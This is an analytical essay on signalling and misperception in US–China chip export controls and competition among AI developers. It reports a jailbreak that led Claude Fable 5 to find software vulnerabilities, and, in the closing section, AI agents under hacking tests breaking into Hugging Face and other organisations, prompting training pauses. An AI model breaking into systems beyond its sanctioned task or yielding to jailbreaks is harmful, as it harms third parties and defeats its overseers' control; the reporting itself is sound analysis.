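To an observer in Beijing, the companies' losses were good evidence that Washington was serious but poor evidence of what it wanted. A government worried only about weapons might have accepted those losses, and so might one that wanted to hold back the whole Chinese economy.

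Later events made the controls look less like a "small yard." Nvidia began selling China a version of its best chip that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second, and in October 2023 BIS rewrote the limits to cover it. American officials saw this as closing a loophole, but a Chinese official who had predicted in 2022 that the controls would keep growing could see it as confirmation.

### The H20 and a remark on television

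Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to comply with the 2023 limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration told the company it would need a licence to sell H20s to China, because they might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia recorded a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use. It also lost $2.5 billion in sales that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the next.

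In July the administration reversed itself and promised licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the decision on CNBC on 15 July, answering critics at home who had accused the administration of arming a rival. He said that the United States did not sell China its best, second-best or even third-best chips, and that the idea was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack".

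On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20. The Financial Times, citing unnamed people with knowledge of the decision, reported on 21 August that some senior Chinese leaders had found Lutnick's remarks insulting, and that the regulator and two other agencies had then looked for ways to discourage purchases. Later that month Nvidia said it might ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s in the following quarter if political problems eased, but it sold about $50 million worth.

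The remark is unlikely to explain most of that shortfall. Bloomberg had reported in September 2024 that Chinese regulators were urging companies to avoid the H20 and buy domestic chips. In March 2025 the Financial Times described Chinese energy-efficiency guidance that the H20 did not meet. It later reported that the internet regulator had told large companies in September 2025 to stop buying a different Nvidia chip, which Lutnick had not disparaged. If there was already an 80% chance that Beijing would block the H20 sales, the remark cost Nvidia an expected 20% of them, or $0.4 billion to $1 billion.

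Lutnick said that the United States wanted Chinese developers to depend on American technology, and Chinese officials believed him, so this case also shows no clear misperception. He misjudged who his audience was. In the classification of signals by intention and foresight, the remark was an unintentional signal to Beijing, with adverse consequences he seems not to have expected.

Beijing may have learned more from the terms of the reversal than from the interview. Lutnick linked the H20 licences to a deal on rare-earth magnets, and in August Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. Such a payment would not reduce the danger of a chip being used in a Chinese supercomputer, so a Chinese observer could reasonably conclude that American security objections were negotiable. That observer might then give less weight to a later objection that was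 sincere.

### Location checks and backdoors

In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to include a way to check their location. The bill was meant to catch smuggling, since a chip sold to a company in Malaysia might end up in Shenzhen. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also recommended exploring location checks.

One proposed method of checking a chip's location relies on the speed of light. Suppose a trusted server in Singapore sends a chip a question, and the chip's signed answer arrives 5 milliseconds later. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so for the signal to get there and back in that time, the chip must be at most 500 kilometres away. Beijing is about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, so an answer from there would take at least 45 milliseconds. A slow answer doesn't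 prove that someone has smuggled the chip, because the network might be congested. The check does not let anyone read the chip's data or switch it off.

The Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia to explain the risk of "backdoors", hidden ways for an outsider to get into its chips. The regulator cited American lawmakers' demands for tracking and claims by American experts that the chips could already be tracked and shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors. It also shared the regulator's objection to such features, arguing publicly that kill switches would be a gift to hackers.

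The regulator published no technical evidence, and it acted two weeks after Washington had allowed H20 sales to resume, when Beijing had other reasons to discourage them. This suggests that its stated worry was a pretext, but the worry had some basis. Representative Bill Foster, who backed location checks in the House, had told Reuters in May that he also wanted to prevent chips from starting if their owner had no proper licence, which is a kind of remote control. Reuters reported in August that American authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of servers containing AI chips. The trackers were separate from Nvidia's chips, but a Chinese buyer would find it hard to be sure of that.

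A foreign buyer cannot easily verify that a chip's software does only what the seller describes. An update that adds a harmless location check could also add undisclosed functions. Cotton's bill was not yet law, and he faced no consequences for proposing it, but Nvidia had to answer for it in Beijing.

### The affiliates rule and rare earths

BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that cannot receive American technology without a licence. Until September 2025, a listed company could often avoid this restriction by buying through a subsidiary that was not on the list. The affiliates rule extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) compares it to the Treasury's 50% rule for financial sanctions. The cost to American exporters is hard to estimate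 because much of it comes from tracing who owns each customer and turning away those whose ownership is unclear.

The rule came within weeks of trade talks in Madrid and a telephone call between Trump and Xi. China's Commerce Ministry later complained that Washington had introduced a series of restrictions in the roughly three weeks after Madrid. On 9 October the ministry announced much wider controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and chip-making equipment. Some foreign-made goods would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. The ministry would also examine case by case any use of the metals in advanced chips or in AI with potential military applications.

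American officials described this as an attempt to control the world's supply chains, and the next day Trump threatened an additional tariff of 100%. The Chinese ministry replied that its controls were not a ban and that it would approve legitimate civilian uses. The two governments had swapped the positions they took in 2022, with Beijing now calling its controls limited and Washington calling them aggression.

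Beijing's anger at the timing may have been real, but the affiliates rule was probably not the only cause of the October controls. Rules that detailed usually take longer than ten days to draft. China had also done something similar before, as the table shows.

| Date | American step | Chinese step |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Wider controls on chips and chip-making equipment | Ban on exports to the US of gallium, germanium and antimony |
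| April 2025 | Tariffs on most trading partners | Controls on seven rare earths |
| September–October 2025 | Affiliates rule | Wider rare-earth controls |
| November 2025 | One-year suspension of the affiliates rule | One-year suspension of the October controls |
| November 2026 | Suspension extended to 10 January 2027 | Suspension extended to 10 January 2027 |

The April controls had put effective pressure on Washington. China's exports of rare-earth magnets in May 2025 were 74% lower than a year earlier, carmakers abroad ran short, and Washington negotiated. China lost export revenue too, but little for an economy of its size. It will lose more later if customers find other suppliers. According to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), American officials have repeatedly urged the world's major economies to look for them.

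Washington may not have planned the timing of its rule either. Officials and lawyers had discussed a 50% rule for years, and BIS could have issued it as ordinary enforcement without considering how it would look after the Madrid talks. The rule also caused trouble for allies. The Dutch chipmaker Nexperia belonged to Wingtech, a Chinese company on the US Entity List. The day after the rule appeared, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, citing problems with its management. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, and carmakers including Honda had to cut production.

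Trump and Xi settled the dispute in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. Crowell & Moring explain that Washington agreed to suspend the affiliates rule in exchange for China suspending its rare-earth restrictions. The dispute ended through a trade rather than an explanation, which suggests that it was not mainly a misunderstanding and that each side correctly saw the other's measure as harmful and wanted it gone.

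Both sides kept the ability to resume their restrictions. BIS can reinstate its rule without further notice. Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that in November 2026 China extended its own pause by only two months. China has separately suspended its 2024 mineral ban until 27 January 2027. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA that this was an extension of a suspension and did not eliminate China's export controls, and that the ban on sales to American military users remains in force. Suspensions that can end so easily are weak evidence of either government's long-term intentions, and the short extensions are just as likely to reflect the schedule of the tariff talks.

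### Offering China a better chip

In December 2025 Trump went further and said that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20. BIS published the terms in January 2026, under which it would consider applications case by case instead of refusing them by default. Exports to China could not exceed half the number of chips sold to American customers, laboratories in the United States had to test the chips first, and the government would collect a 25% tariff as they passed through the country. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) quotes Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, as saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

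Washington's decision to relax its restriction on H200 exports appeared to be a major concession, because it had defended the restriction as vital to national security. A government that considered only the size of the concession should have been reassured, but China restricted imports of the chip. By November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, although several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

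Chinese officials had little need to guess at the motive. Transformer reports that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had argued that it was better for Chinese AI systems to run on American chips than for China to have an incentive to build its own. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for the sales, arguing that keeping American chipmakers out would help their Chinese competitors. Any official in Beijing who agreed with Huang had a good reason to keep most of the chips out. Letting in a few thousand at a time fits this explanation, because it helps companies that urgently need computing power while leaving most of the demand to domestic manufacturers.

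On 17 November 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China, and gave no reason. The decision has several plausible explanations. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at CSET, told TechCrunch that China had already largely refused deliveries. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* describes closer scrutiny of the company's Chinese business after Huang resigned the week before. The strategist Dilin Wu thought Nvidia wanted to reassure regulators that compliance came first.

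If that was the message, it cost Nvidia little to send. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of the licensed chips to China in the previous quarter, about 2% of its reported revenue of $115.8 billion. Beijing was already blocking the sales, so giving them up cost even less, and a company with no interest in compliance might have done the same.

Mathur (2026) reports in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* that the US government had moved the day before to restrict exports to foreign data centres that give Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips. The investment bank Jefferies thought this could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the next year. Kress expected no effect on total revenue, because other customers were waiting for the chips. An analyst in Beijing who used the bank's figure would think Washington had accepted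 a large loss to hold China back, while one who believed Kress would think the restriction cost almost nothing. China's Commerce Ministry promised countermeasures but did not estimate what the rules had cost the United States.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Washington may have accidentally sent its allies a damaging signal in June 2026 when it restricted access to two American AI models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for public use, while Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected partners for cyber defence. On 12 June the Commerce Department placed both under export controls that barred all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using them. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it could not check nationality in real time and therefore cut off everyone.

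The stated reason was security. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, that led the model to identify software vulnerabilities. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government's own systems were better protected, perhaps for a few weeks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls the order a misunderstanding. The company later reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report.

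That account comes from the party with the most to gain from it, but outsiders made similar points. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts wrote to Lutnick and another official that the models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. The blogger thezvi argued in *AI #173* that the supposed jailbreak amounted to asking the model to fix some code, and that no developer could block such requests without making the model worse at programming.

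Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says that it stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also interrupts harmless coding work more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. DW reports that Lutnick's letter, seen by Reuters, made the decision depend on Anthropic's promise to look for and deal with security problems. Defenders of the order can argue that it got a real weakness fixed in under three weeks.

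Foreign politicians focused more on who could switch the model off than on the jailbreak. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed overreliance on certain models and said it was never a good idea to have only one option, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, who oversees technology sovereignty for the European Union, called the cut-off "another wake-up call". AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) lists the French politicians Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella and the Dutch politician Geert Wilders, who agree on little else, among those calling for AI sovereignty. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the kill switch on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* reports that politicians in several countries described access to such models as "critical infrastructure".

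Customers drew a similar conclusion about their AI suppliers. The research firm Gartner warned that a supplier could now fail because its government intervened, even if the supplier performed well. Gartner thought no government had previously blocked a model that people were already using. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that Chinese models would be an attractive backup for some purposes, especially when companies can download and run them themselves.

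The order conflicted with the administration's programme to promote exports of American AI, which Kerry (2026) notes in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*. Kerry argues that the administration treated allies as adversaries. This may have been unintentional. An executive order earlier that month had made government testing of new models voluntary and avoided any licensing system. Export controls were a power the government already had, and they work by separating Americans from foreigners. The insult to allies may therefore have been a side effect of using export controls to target one company's product.

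Some observers suspected that the order's real target was Anthropic. The Defense Department had already blacklisted the company, so the order could look like a continuation of that dispute. The evidence for this is mixed. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners, which suggests a broader worry about powerful models.

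Even without knowing the motive, foreign governments learned that Washington could cut off an American model within hours and was willing to do so without consulting them. A Canadian minister would have been right to conclude that Canada needed a second supplier, though not that Washington regarded Canada as an enemy.

Some of the alarm was convenient for supporters of sovereign AI, who now had an excellent example of the risk of relying on foreign technology. The EU had launched its plan to reduce that reliance early in June, before the order, and Kerry counts 46 governments that are funding about 135 sovereign AI projects. Governments' actions in private also showed how few alternatives they had. According to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks*, Britain and the EU lobbied for exemptions to get the models back. Leicht pointed out that no other country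 was close enough in data centres or chips to make the administration reconsider. The harm to the United States may therefore be small for some years and grow only if the foreign projects succeed.

### Race rhetoric and its second audience

Kerry had seen a similar mistake in 2013, when he was acting commerce secretary. Newspapers had revealed PRISM, a programme through which American intelligence collected foreigners' communications from internet companies, and President Obama told Americans that the surveillance did not apply to US citizens. Kerry says this made matters worse, because everyone else heard that it applied to them.

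Much of the talk of an AI race with China is likewise part of arguments between Americans. When California considered requiring safety tests for powerful models in 2024, a campaign funded by the investors Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would let China take the lead. OpenAI's 2025 proposals for the AI Action Plan mention China more than 30 times, partly to argue for building data centres faster and loosening copyright rules. According to Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up, which one official later decided was a sales pitch.

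The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, opens with the claim that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The researcher Samm Sacks was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference at the time, and a Chinese participant at a meeting there said that the opening line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single anecdote, but the rhetoric could plausibly do harm by giving Chinese officials who want faster development an American statement to quote when their more cautious colleagues have nothing comparable.

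Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, make the broadest case against the race metaphor. They argue that AI competition has no finish line, that the knowledge behind a lead soon reaches competitors through published papers, copied outputs and departing staff, and that racing rewards companies for neglecting safety. They also think the metaphor can create the rivalry it describes by setting off a security dilemma.

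People who use the metaphor mostly reply that the rivalry exists whatever anyone calls it. China announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030. The view is not confined to Republicans or companies with a commercial interest. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has warned that a country that falls behind in AI will fall behind everywhere. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth openly accepts some loss of safety, and has said that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully share human goals. On this view, softer language might lead Americans to build less without changing what China builds.

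The critics have a good argument that the Chinese government is not running a state project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Transformer finds no mention of AGI in China's AI+ Initiative, its main plan for spreading AI through the economy, and no concerted attempt by the government to concentrate computing power, which such a project would require. The latest Five-Year Plan promises only to "explore" paths to AGI. If the critics are right, many American speakers have misread China's aims and are repeating the error in public. But a government planning a secret project would also leave it out of published plans, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek do say that they are pursuing AGI.

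An analyst in Beijing can learn little about what Washington will do next from an American politician's promise to win the AI race. Politicians give up nothing by making the promise, and Americans have used it to support opposite policies. Biden's officials invoked the race to justify denying China advanced chips, and Trump's officials invoked it to justify selling them.

A president's promise of AI dominance may indicate what Washington will find hard to do. He will be accused of surrender if he later agrees to slow down, so the promise constrains him a little even if he made it to please voters. Analysts who ignore such speeches would miss this, though treating the speeches as a war plan would be a bigger mistake. The export rules are better evidence of US plans because they at least forced someone to give up revenue.

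## How AI companies misread one another

The most direct measurements of misperception in AI competition come from business surveys, because companies sometimes let researchers ask what they believe about a rival and then check the answers, which foreign ministries rarely allow.

### What companies believe about their competitors

In the last quarter of 2025, the European Central Bank (ECB) included an experiment in its regular survey of how companies get finance. *Innovation without Borders?* (Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 3,316 companies in twelve countries. The ECB and the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) in the United States each published a version of the paper, but both describe the same experiment and so count as one piece of evidence.

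A senior executive at each company estimated what share of companies of about the same size in the same sector had invested in AI by June 2025. They gave one figure for their own country and another for Germany, France and Italy. Interviewers told a random half of the executives the shares that an earlier round of the survey had found. All the executives then predicted how many competitors would invest in AI over the next year, and how much of their own company's investment would go to AI.

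Most companies underestimated how much their competitors had invested. The average estimate was 14 percentage points too low for domestic competitors and 7 points too low for those in the three large economies. In the ECB version, Baumann and colleagues also give an average gap of more than 20 points. That figure may be higher because it counts the size of each error regardless of direction, whereas overestimates cancel some of the underestimates in the other two averages.

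Executives also had little idea how common AI investment was in their own country. The real share of companies investing in AI ranged from 20% in Greece to 48% in Austria, but the average domestic estimate in each country was between about 12% and 22%. Executives in all twelve countries thought AI investment was more common in Germany, France and Italy than at home, although the real share in six of the twelve was above the average for those three.

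The correct figures changed both beliefs and plans.

| Average answer | Companies without the correct figures | Companies with them |
|---|---|---|
| Share of domestic competitors expected to invest in AI | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Share of German, French and Italian competitors expected to invest in AI | 28.2% | 31.5% |
| Share of the company's own investment planned for AI | 8.3% | 10.1% |

All three differences are very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). Companies gave a weight of about 0.35 to the new information and about 0.65 to their earlier belief. For example, a company that thought 16% of its domestic competitors had invested, and then heard that the real figure was 30%, would raise its estimate to about 21%.

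The change in plans came from beliefs about domestic competitors. For each extra percentage point of domestic competitors that a company expected to invest in AI, it raised its own planned AI share by 0.57 points. Beliefs about foreign competitors had no significant effect. A company may worry more about losing customers to a domestic competitor, or it may learn more from one about whether AI is profitable in similar conditions. The effect was stronger in less concentrated markets, which suggests that competition is at least part of the reason.

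These are plans, and the companies may not have carried them out. The "correct" figures were also estimates, based on 56 companies on average and in one case on only three. Baumann and colleagues doubt that this explains much of the gap, because the errors were so large and mostly in one direction.

An earlier experiment with about 3,000 Italian companies found a similar error but a different response. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Competing in the Dark*, these companies underestimated the share of their competitors using AI or robotics by 24.6 percentage points on average. Correcting the error increased their plans to adopt robots but hardly changed their plans for AI. One possible reason is that about half already planned to use AI by 2027. Another is that many companies were only experimenting with AI, so a competitor's use of it was weak evidence that it was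 worth having.

These companies underestimated how much their competitors were doing, and the European ones planned to invest more when they found out. This fits poorly with the expectation that misperception drives an AI race. In a spiral, each side overestimates the threat from the other, and better information would calm both.

This doesn't carry over directly to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Most companies in the European survey adopt AI that others have built, and more than half employ fewer than 15 people. OpenAI already knows that Anthropic has invested in AI. It is more likely to be wrong about how good Anthropic's next model is or when it will appear. Frontier developers, the companies building the most capable models, also sell worldwide, so they probably pay more attention to foreign competitors than a Portuguese construction company does.

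### Data centres that keep competitors out

A frontier developer can learn something about a rival from the data centres the rival builds. Economists have long studied how a company might use such investments to deter others from entering its market. In 1980 Avinash Dixit showed how this can work even when the newcomer knows exactly what the established company is doing.

Suppose the price of an AI service is 100 minus the total number of units that companies sell. The computing capacity for each unit costs 30, and running it costs another 10. If an established company and a newcomer both buy capacity as they need it, each unit costs them 40. Each company does best to sell 20 units at a price of 60, for a profit of 400.

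Now suppose the established company has already built capacity for 40 units. Because it has already paid for this capacity, it counts only the running cost of 10 per unit, and it does best to use all 40. The most the newcomer can then earn is 100, by selling 10 units at a price of 50. If training a competitive model costs 250, the newcomer would enter in the first case and stay out in the second. The established company earns 800 if it builds early and has the market to itself, compared with 400 if it waits and shares the market.

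The data centre, unlike a pure sunk cost, changes what the established company does later, because running it at full capacity becomes the most profitable choice. Mobilisation has a similar effect in Slantchev's model of military crises.

A newcomer can still misread the investment. If it thinks the established company has capacity for only 20 units, it will pay 250 to train a model, expecting to earn 400. Once it discovers the real capacity and adjusts, it earns only 100, a loss of 150 after the training cost. The established company earns 400 instead of 800. Capacity deters newcomers only if they know about it, so developers have a reason to publicise their data centres and to exaggerate their capacity.

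The opposite error would help the established company. Suppose it built the data centre for research and had no plans to serve more customers. A potential competitor that wrongly assumed it did have such plans might decide not to enter the market, even though the company was not trying to discourage anyone.

AI chips may also be a weaker deterrent than a specialised factory, because their owner can rent them out. If other companies would pay 30 to rent each unit of capacity, the established company again faces a cost of 40 for each unit it uses, including the rent it gives up. It then has no reason to flood the market, and the newcomer can expect to earn 400. Deterrence should therefore be weakest when computing power is scarce and companies willing to rent it are easy to find. This is hard to test on real developers, because a company that decides not to build a competing model has little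 reason to explain why.

### When each company waits for the other to launch

The timing of a launch depends on guesses about rivals. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies that can each release an AI system now or test it first. Each system may be unsafe, and releasing it would reveal this. The first company to release gains a larger market share. Because the developers use similar methods, a fault in one system makes a fault in the other more likely.

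If the first mover stands to gain a large advantage, two competing companies may both release too early, which Choi and colleagues call a race to the bottom. But if testing is unreliable, each may wait for the other to release and discover the danger. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a company that delays its release is being cautious or is waiting for its rival to take the risk first.

In some versions of the model, the outcome is stable if both companies release early or if both wait, so each company does what it expects the other to do. Choi and colleagues attribute early release in these cases to fear of missing out. The companies are in the same position as the states in Kydd's account of mistrust, except that they are deciding whether to release early rather than whether to arm. If the stakes are like those in the earlier arming example, a company should wait only if it is at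 least two-thirds sure that its rival will wait too.

A company that thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival will release early will therefore wait. If a rumour raises that estimate to 40%, the company will release early, even if the rumour is false. The rumour is not part of the published model, in which companies predict each other correctly, but real competitors often hear rumours about each other.

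### Companies that overstate their AI investment

Public disclosures could correct such errors if companies described themselves accurately. To test this, Ju (2025), in *Caught up in the AI rat race*, ranked American listed companies against their peers by how much their annual reports or earnings calls discussed past AI investment, and again by their share of employees with AI skills, used to estimate actual investment. A company that ranks much higher for talk than for staff is probably exaggerating, which US regulators call "AI washing", while one that ranks much lower is disclosing unusually little.

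Under competition, companies that have fallen behind may exaggerate their AI work to attract capital, and leaders may do so to discourage newcomers. But a company may also keep quiet to avoid helping its competitors. Ju finds that, on average, competition leads to more exaggeration. When competitors' research spending increased relative to a company's own, its talk about AI and its AI staff both increased, but its talk increased more. The gap between the company's rankings on these two measures widened by about 0.8 deciles for each standard deviation of extra competitive pressure.

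That is a modest effect, and hiring is an imperfect measure of investment. A bank that buys excellent AI from a supplier may employ few specialists, so its honest annual report would look exaggerated. But investors' lawsuits over exaggerated AI claims were concentrated among the companies with the highest scores, which suggests that the measure captures some real exaggeration. To check that the pressure came first, Ju also used tax credits that encouraged research by competitors in other states, and found the same result.

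American companies exaggerate their AI investment, while European companies underestimate their competitors'. Both findings can be true because the samples are very different. A small Greek retailer, for example, doesn't hold earnings calls where competitors could hear about its investment. Readers who know that companies exaggerate may also discount what honest ones say, so a developer that really has spent heavily on safety could have trouble convincing anyone.

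### ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the delay of Claude

In the CSET brief *Decoding Intentions*, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner consider how well companies signal their commitment to safety, using OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude as their main examples. OpenAI published a system card with detailed safety tests alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. *Decoding Intentions* finds that researchers received the card well, but that it was less successful in showing OpenAI's commitment to safety because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it.

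OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as a "research preview". It used GPT-3.5, which other OpenAI customers already had, and this is presumably why the company saw no need to publish such detailed safety tests. But ChatGPT's popularity alarmed large technology companies, and Google created a "green lane" to speed AI products through its reviews. OpenAI had intended the system card, but not ChatGPT, as a message about safety. The brief concludes that acts not meant to reveal intentions can drown out deliberate signals.

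The explanation is plausible, but Google's reaction doesn't show that it misread OpenAI's intentions. Google may have learned that there was demand for chatbots when it saw that millions of people liked a competing product. In that case, it would have hurried even if it thought OpenAI was careful.

The brief praises Anthropic for holding Claude back until another company had released a similarly capable product, which it says avoided the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur". It classifies the revenue Anthropic gave up as an installment cost and argues that this loss made the company's commitment to safety more credible. But Anthropic could have ended the delay at any time, so the delay showed what the company had been willing to give up without committing it to anything further.

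The delay was also a strange signal because few people knew about it at the time. Anthropic had a version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but didn't publicly explain its decision to hold the model back until March 2023, when it was about to release it. Outsiders then had to rely largely on the company's own account of its motives. An unprepared company with little computing power would also have waited, and would have had good reason to describe the delay as caution afterwards.

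OpenAI seems to have learned about Anthropic's model but not about Anthropic's decision to hold it back. *The Atlantic* reported in November 2023 that OpenAI's leaders hurried to release ChatGPT after hearing rumours that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. If that is right, Claude's existence helped cause the rush that Anthropic hoped to avoid by not releasing it. In terms of the launch example above, OpenAI would have come to think an early release more likely just as Anthropic was choosing to wait.

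Some of Anthropic's supporters may later have read more into its early caution than the company had promised. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a critic's claim that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. The critic thinks Anthropic broke this commitment with Claude 3 Opus in 2024 and with later models. Others have replied that Anthropic only ever spoke of staying close to the frontier, and that Claude 3 barely advanced it. People who had taken the delay as evidence of a lasting policy could see an ordinary product release as a betrayal.

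### An academic paper and a boardroom dispute

The CSET brief itself became an unintentional signal. Helen Toner, who co-wrote it, sat on OpenAI's board, and the brief appeared in October 2023 while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called her to say the paper "could cause problems", according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*. Toner replied that the paper was merely academic and offered to write an apology to the board. Altman accepted, then emailed OpenAI's executives that he had reprimanded her.

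The Week's *Who is Helen Toner?* (2023) quotes Altman's email, in which he wrote that he and Toner were not "on the same page on the damage of all this" and that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight". Toner had written the brief for policymakers as a Georgetown researcher, and it used the companies as examples of a theory. Altman worried about readers who would see an OpenAI director saying that a competitor took safety more seriously.

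It isn't clear that Altman misread Toner. He could have accepted that the paper was academic and still feared that the FTC would treat it as an insider's admission. If so, he was predicting that the FTC would misread the paper, and whether he was right depends on how the FTC read it. Toner could also have foreseen the problem, since Goffman's advice to keep audiences apart is hard for a company director to follow when she publishes under her own name.

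A less charitable explanation is that Altman used the paper as an excuse to try to remove Toner. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, quoted in Willison (2023), argued that removing her over "an inoffensive page in a paper no one read" would have given Altman a temporary majority on a small board. He could then have appointed directors who agreed with him. On this account, Altman knew the paper was harmless and exaggerated how much it hurt OpenAI.

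Some evidence fits Gwern's explanation. The Star-Advertiser reports that Altman told other directors that Tasha McCauley, another board member, wanted Toner removed. McCauley testified about the episode in 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes Altman's claim as a lie. But Altman might also have misled colleagues to get Toner removed if he sincerely thought her paper was damaging. The false claim is better evidence of how honest he was with the board than of what he thought of the paper.

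The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days. According to Fortune (2024), Toner later said that matters reached a crisis after the paper, but she attributed the dismissal to years of conduct that had left four directors unable to believe what Altman told them. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that he told the board in late 2022 that a safety committee had approved three changes to GPT-4, but Toner later found that it had approved only one. Toner also testified that directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to the Daily Journal.

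Altman's response to the paper therefore mattered partly because the directors already distrusted him. A board that trusted him might have taken his call to Toner as an ordinary complaint about bad publicity. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the jury in Musk's lawsuit sided with OpenAI, but the case was about OpenAI's change from a charity to a profit-seeking business, so the verdict doesn't settle what Altman or Toner intended in 2023.

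### A changed pledge and a model held back

The same questions came up in 2026 about Anthropic's own commitments. In February, the company dropped a pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for the models it was building. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

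A rival could take the change to Anthropic's safety pledge as a sign that the company had become more aggressive, which is how Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* presents it. The change could also mean that Anthropic was admitting what had always been true, that a developer that pauses alone may only lose its place to a less careful one. Or a rival might see weakness, since the change came while Anthropic was in conflict with the Defense Department. These interpretations predict different behaviour. A company that has become more aggressive should start taking risks it would have refused before, while one that has only become more candid should act much as it did.

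The old pledge was meant to bind Anthropic. Anthropic's ability to drop it suggests that it was not very binding, and a rival might now put less trust in similar promises from other developers. The new condition also changes what rivals could infer from a future pause. If Anthropic pauses only when it is well ahead, a rival could take a pause as a sign that Anthropic thinks it has a large lead, and hurry to catch up. Under the old policy, the rival would have learned more about safeguards from the same pause and less about the state of the race.

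Anthropic's decision in April not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public was also ambiguous. The company cited security, but Fortune (2026) reports that some people questioned whether it had enough computing power for a broad release. A shortage was plausible because customers were already complaining that Claude's performance had declined, and Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion.

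Both explanations could be true. A company that can't serve a model to everyone gives up little by limiting access, so a shortage of computing power would make the decision weaker evidence of restraint, but it wouldn't show that the security concerns were false. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June with strong safeguards, which it had lacked in April. That fits the security explanation, but it would also fit if Anthropic had found more computing power in the meantime.

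Others may see such decisions as marketing, because a developer that calls its model too dangerous to release is also telling customers that the model is powerful. OpenAI faced this suspicion in 2019 when it initially withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model. Spence's test helps only a little here, because delay costs a company much more if it has a finished product and eager customers than if its product isn't ready, and outsiders often can't tell which is the case.

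### The training pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI then paused for two weeks part of its reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), the company kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, announced on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

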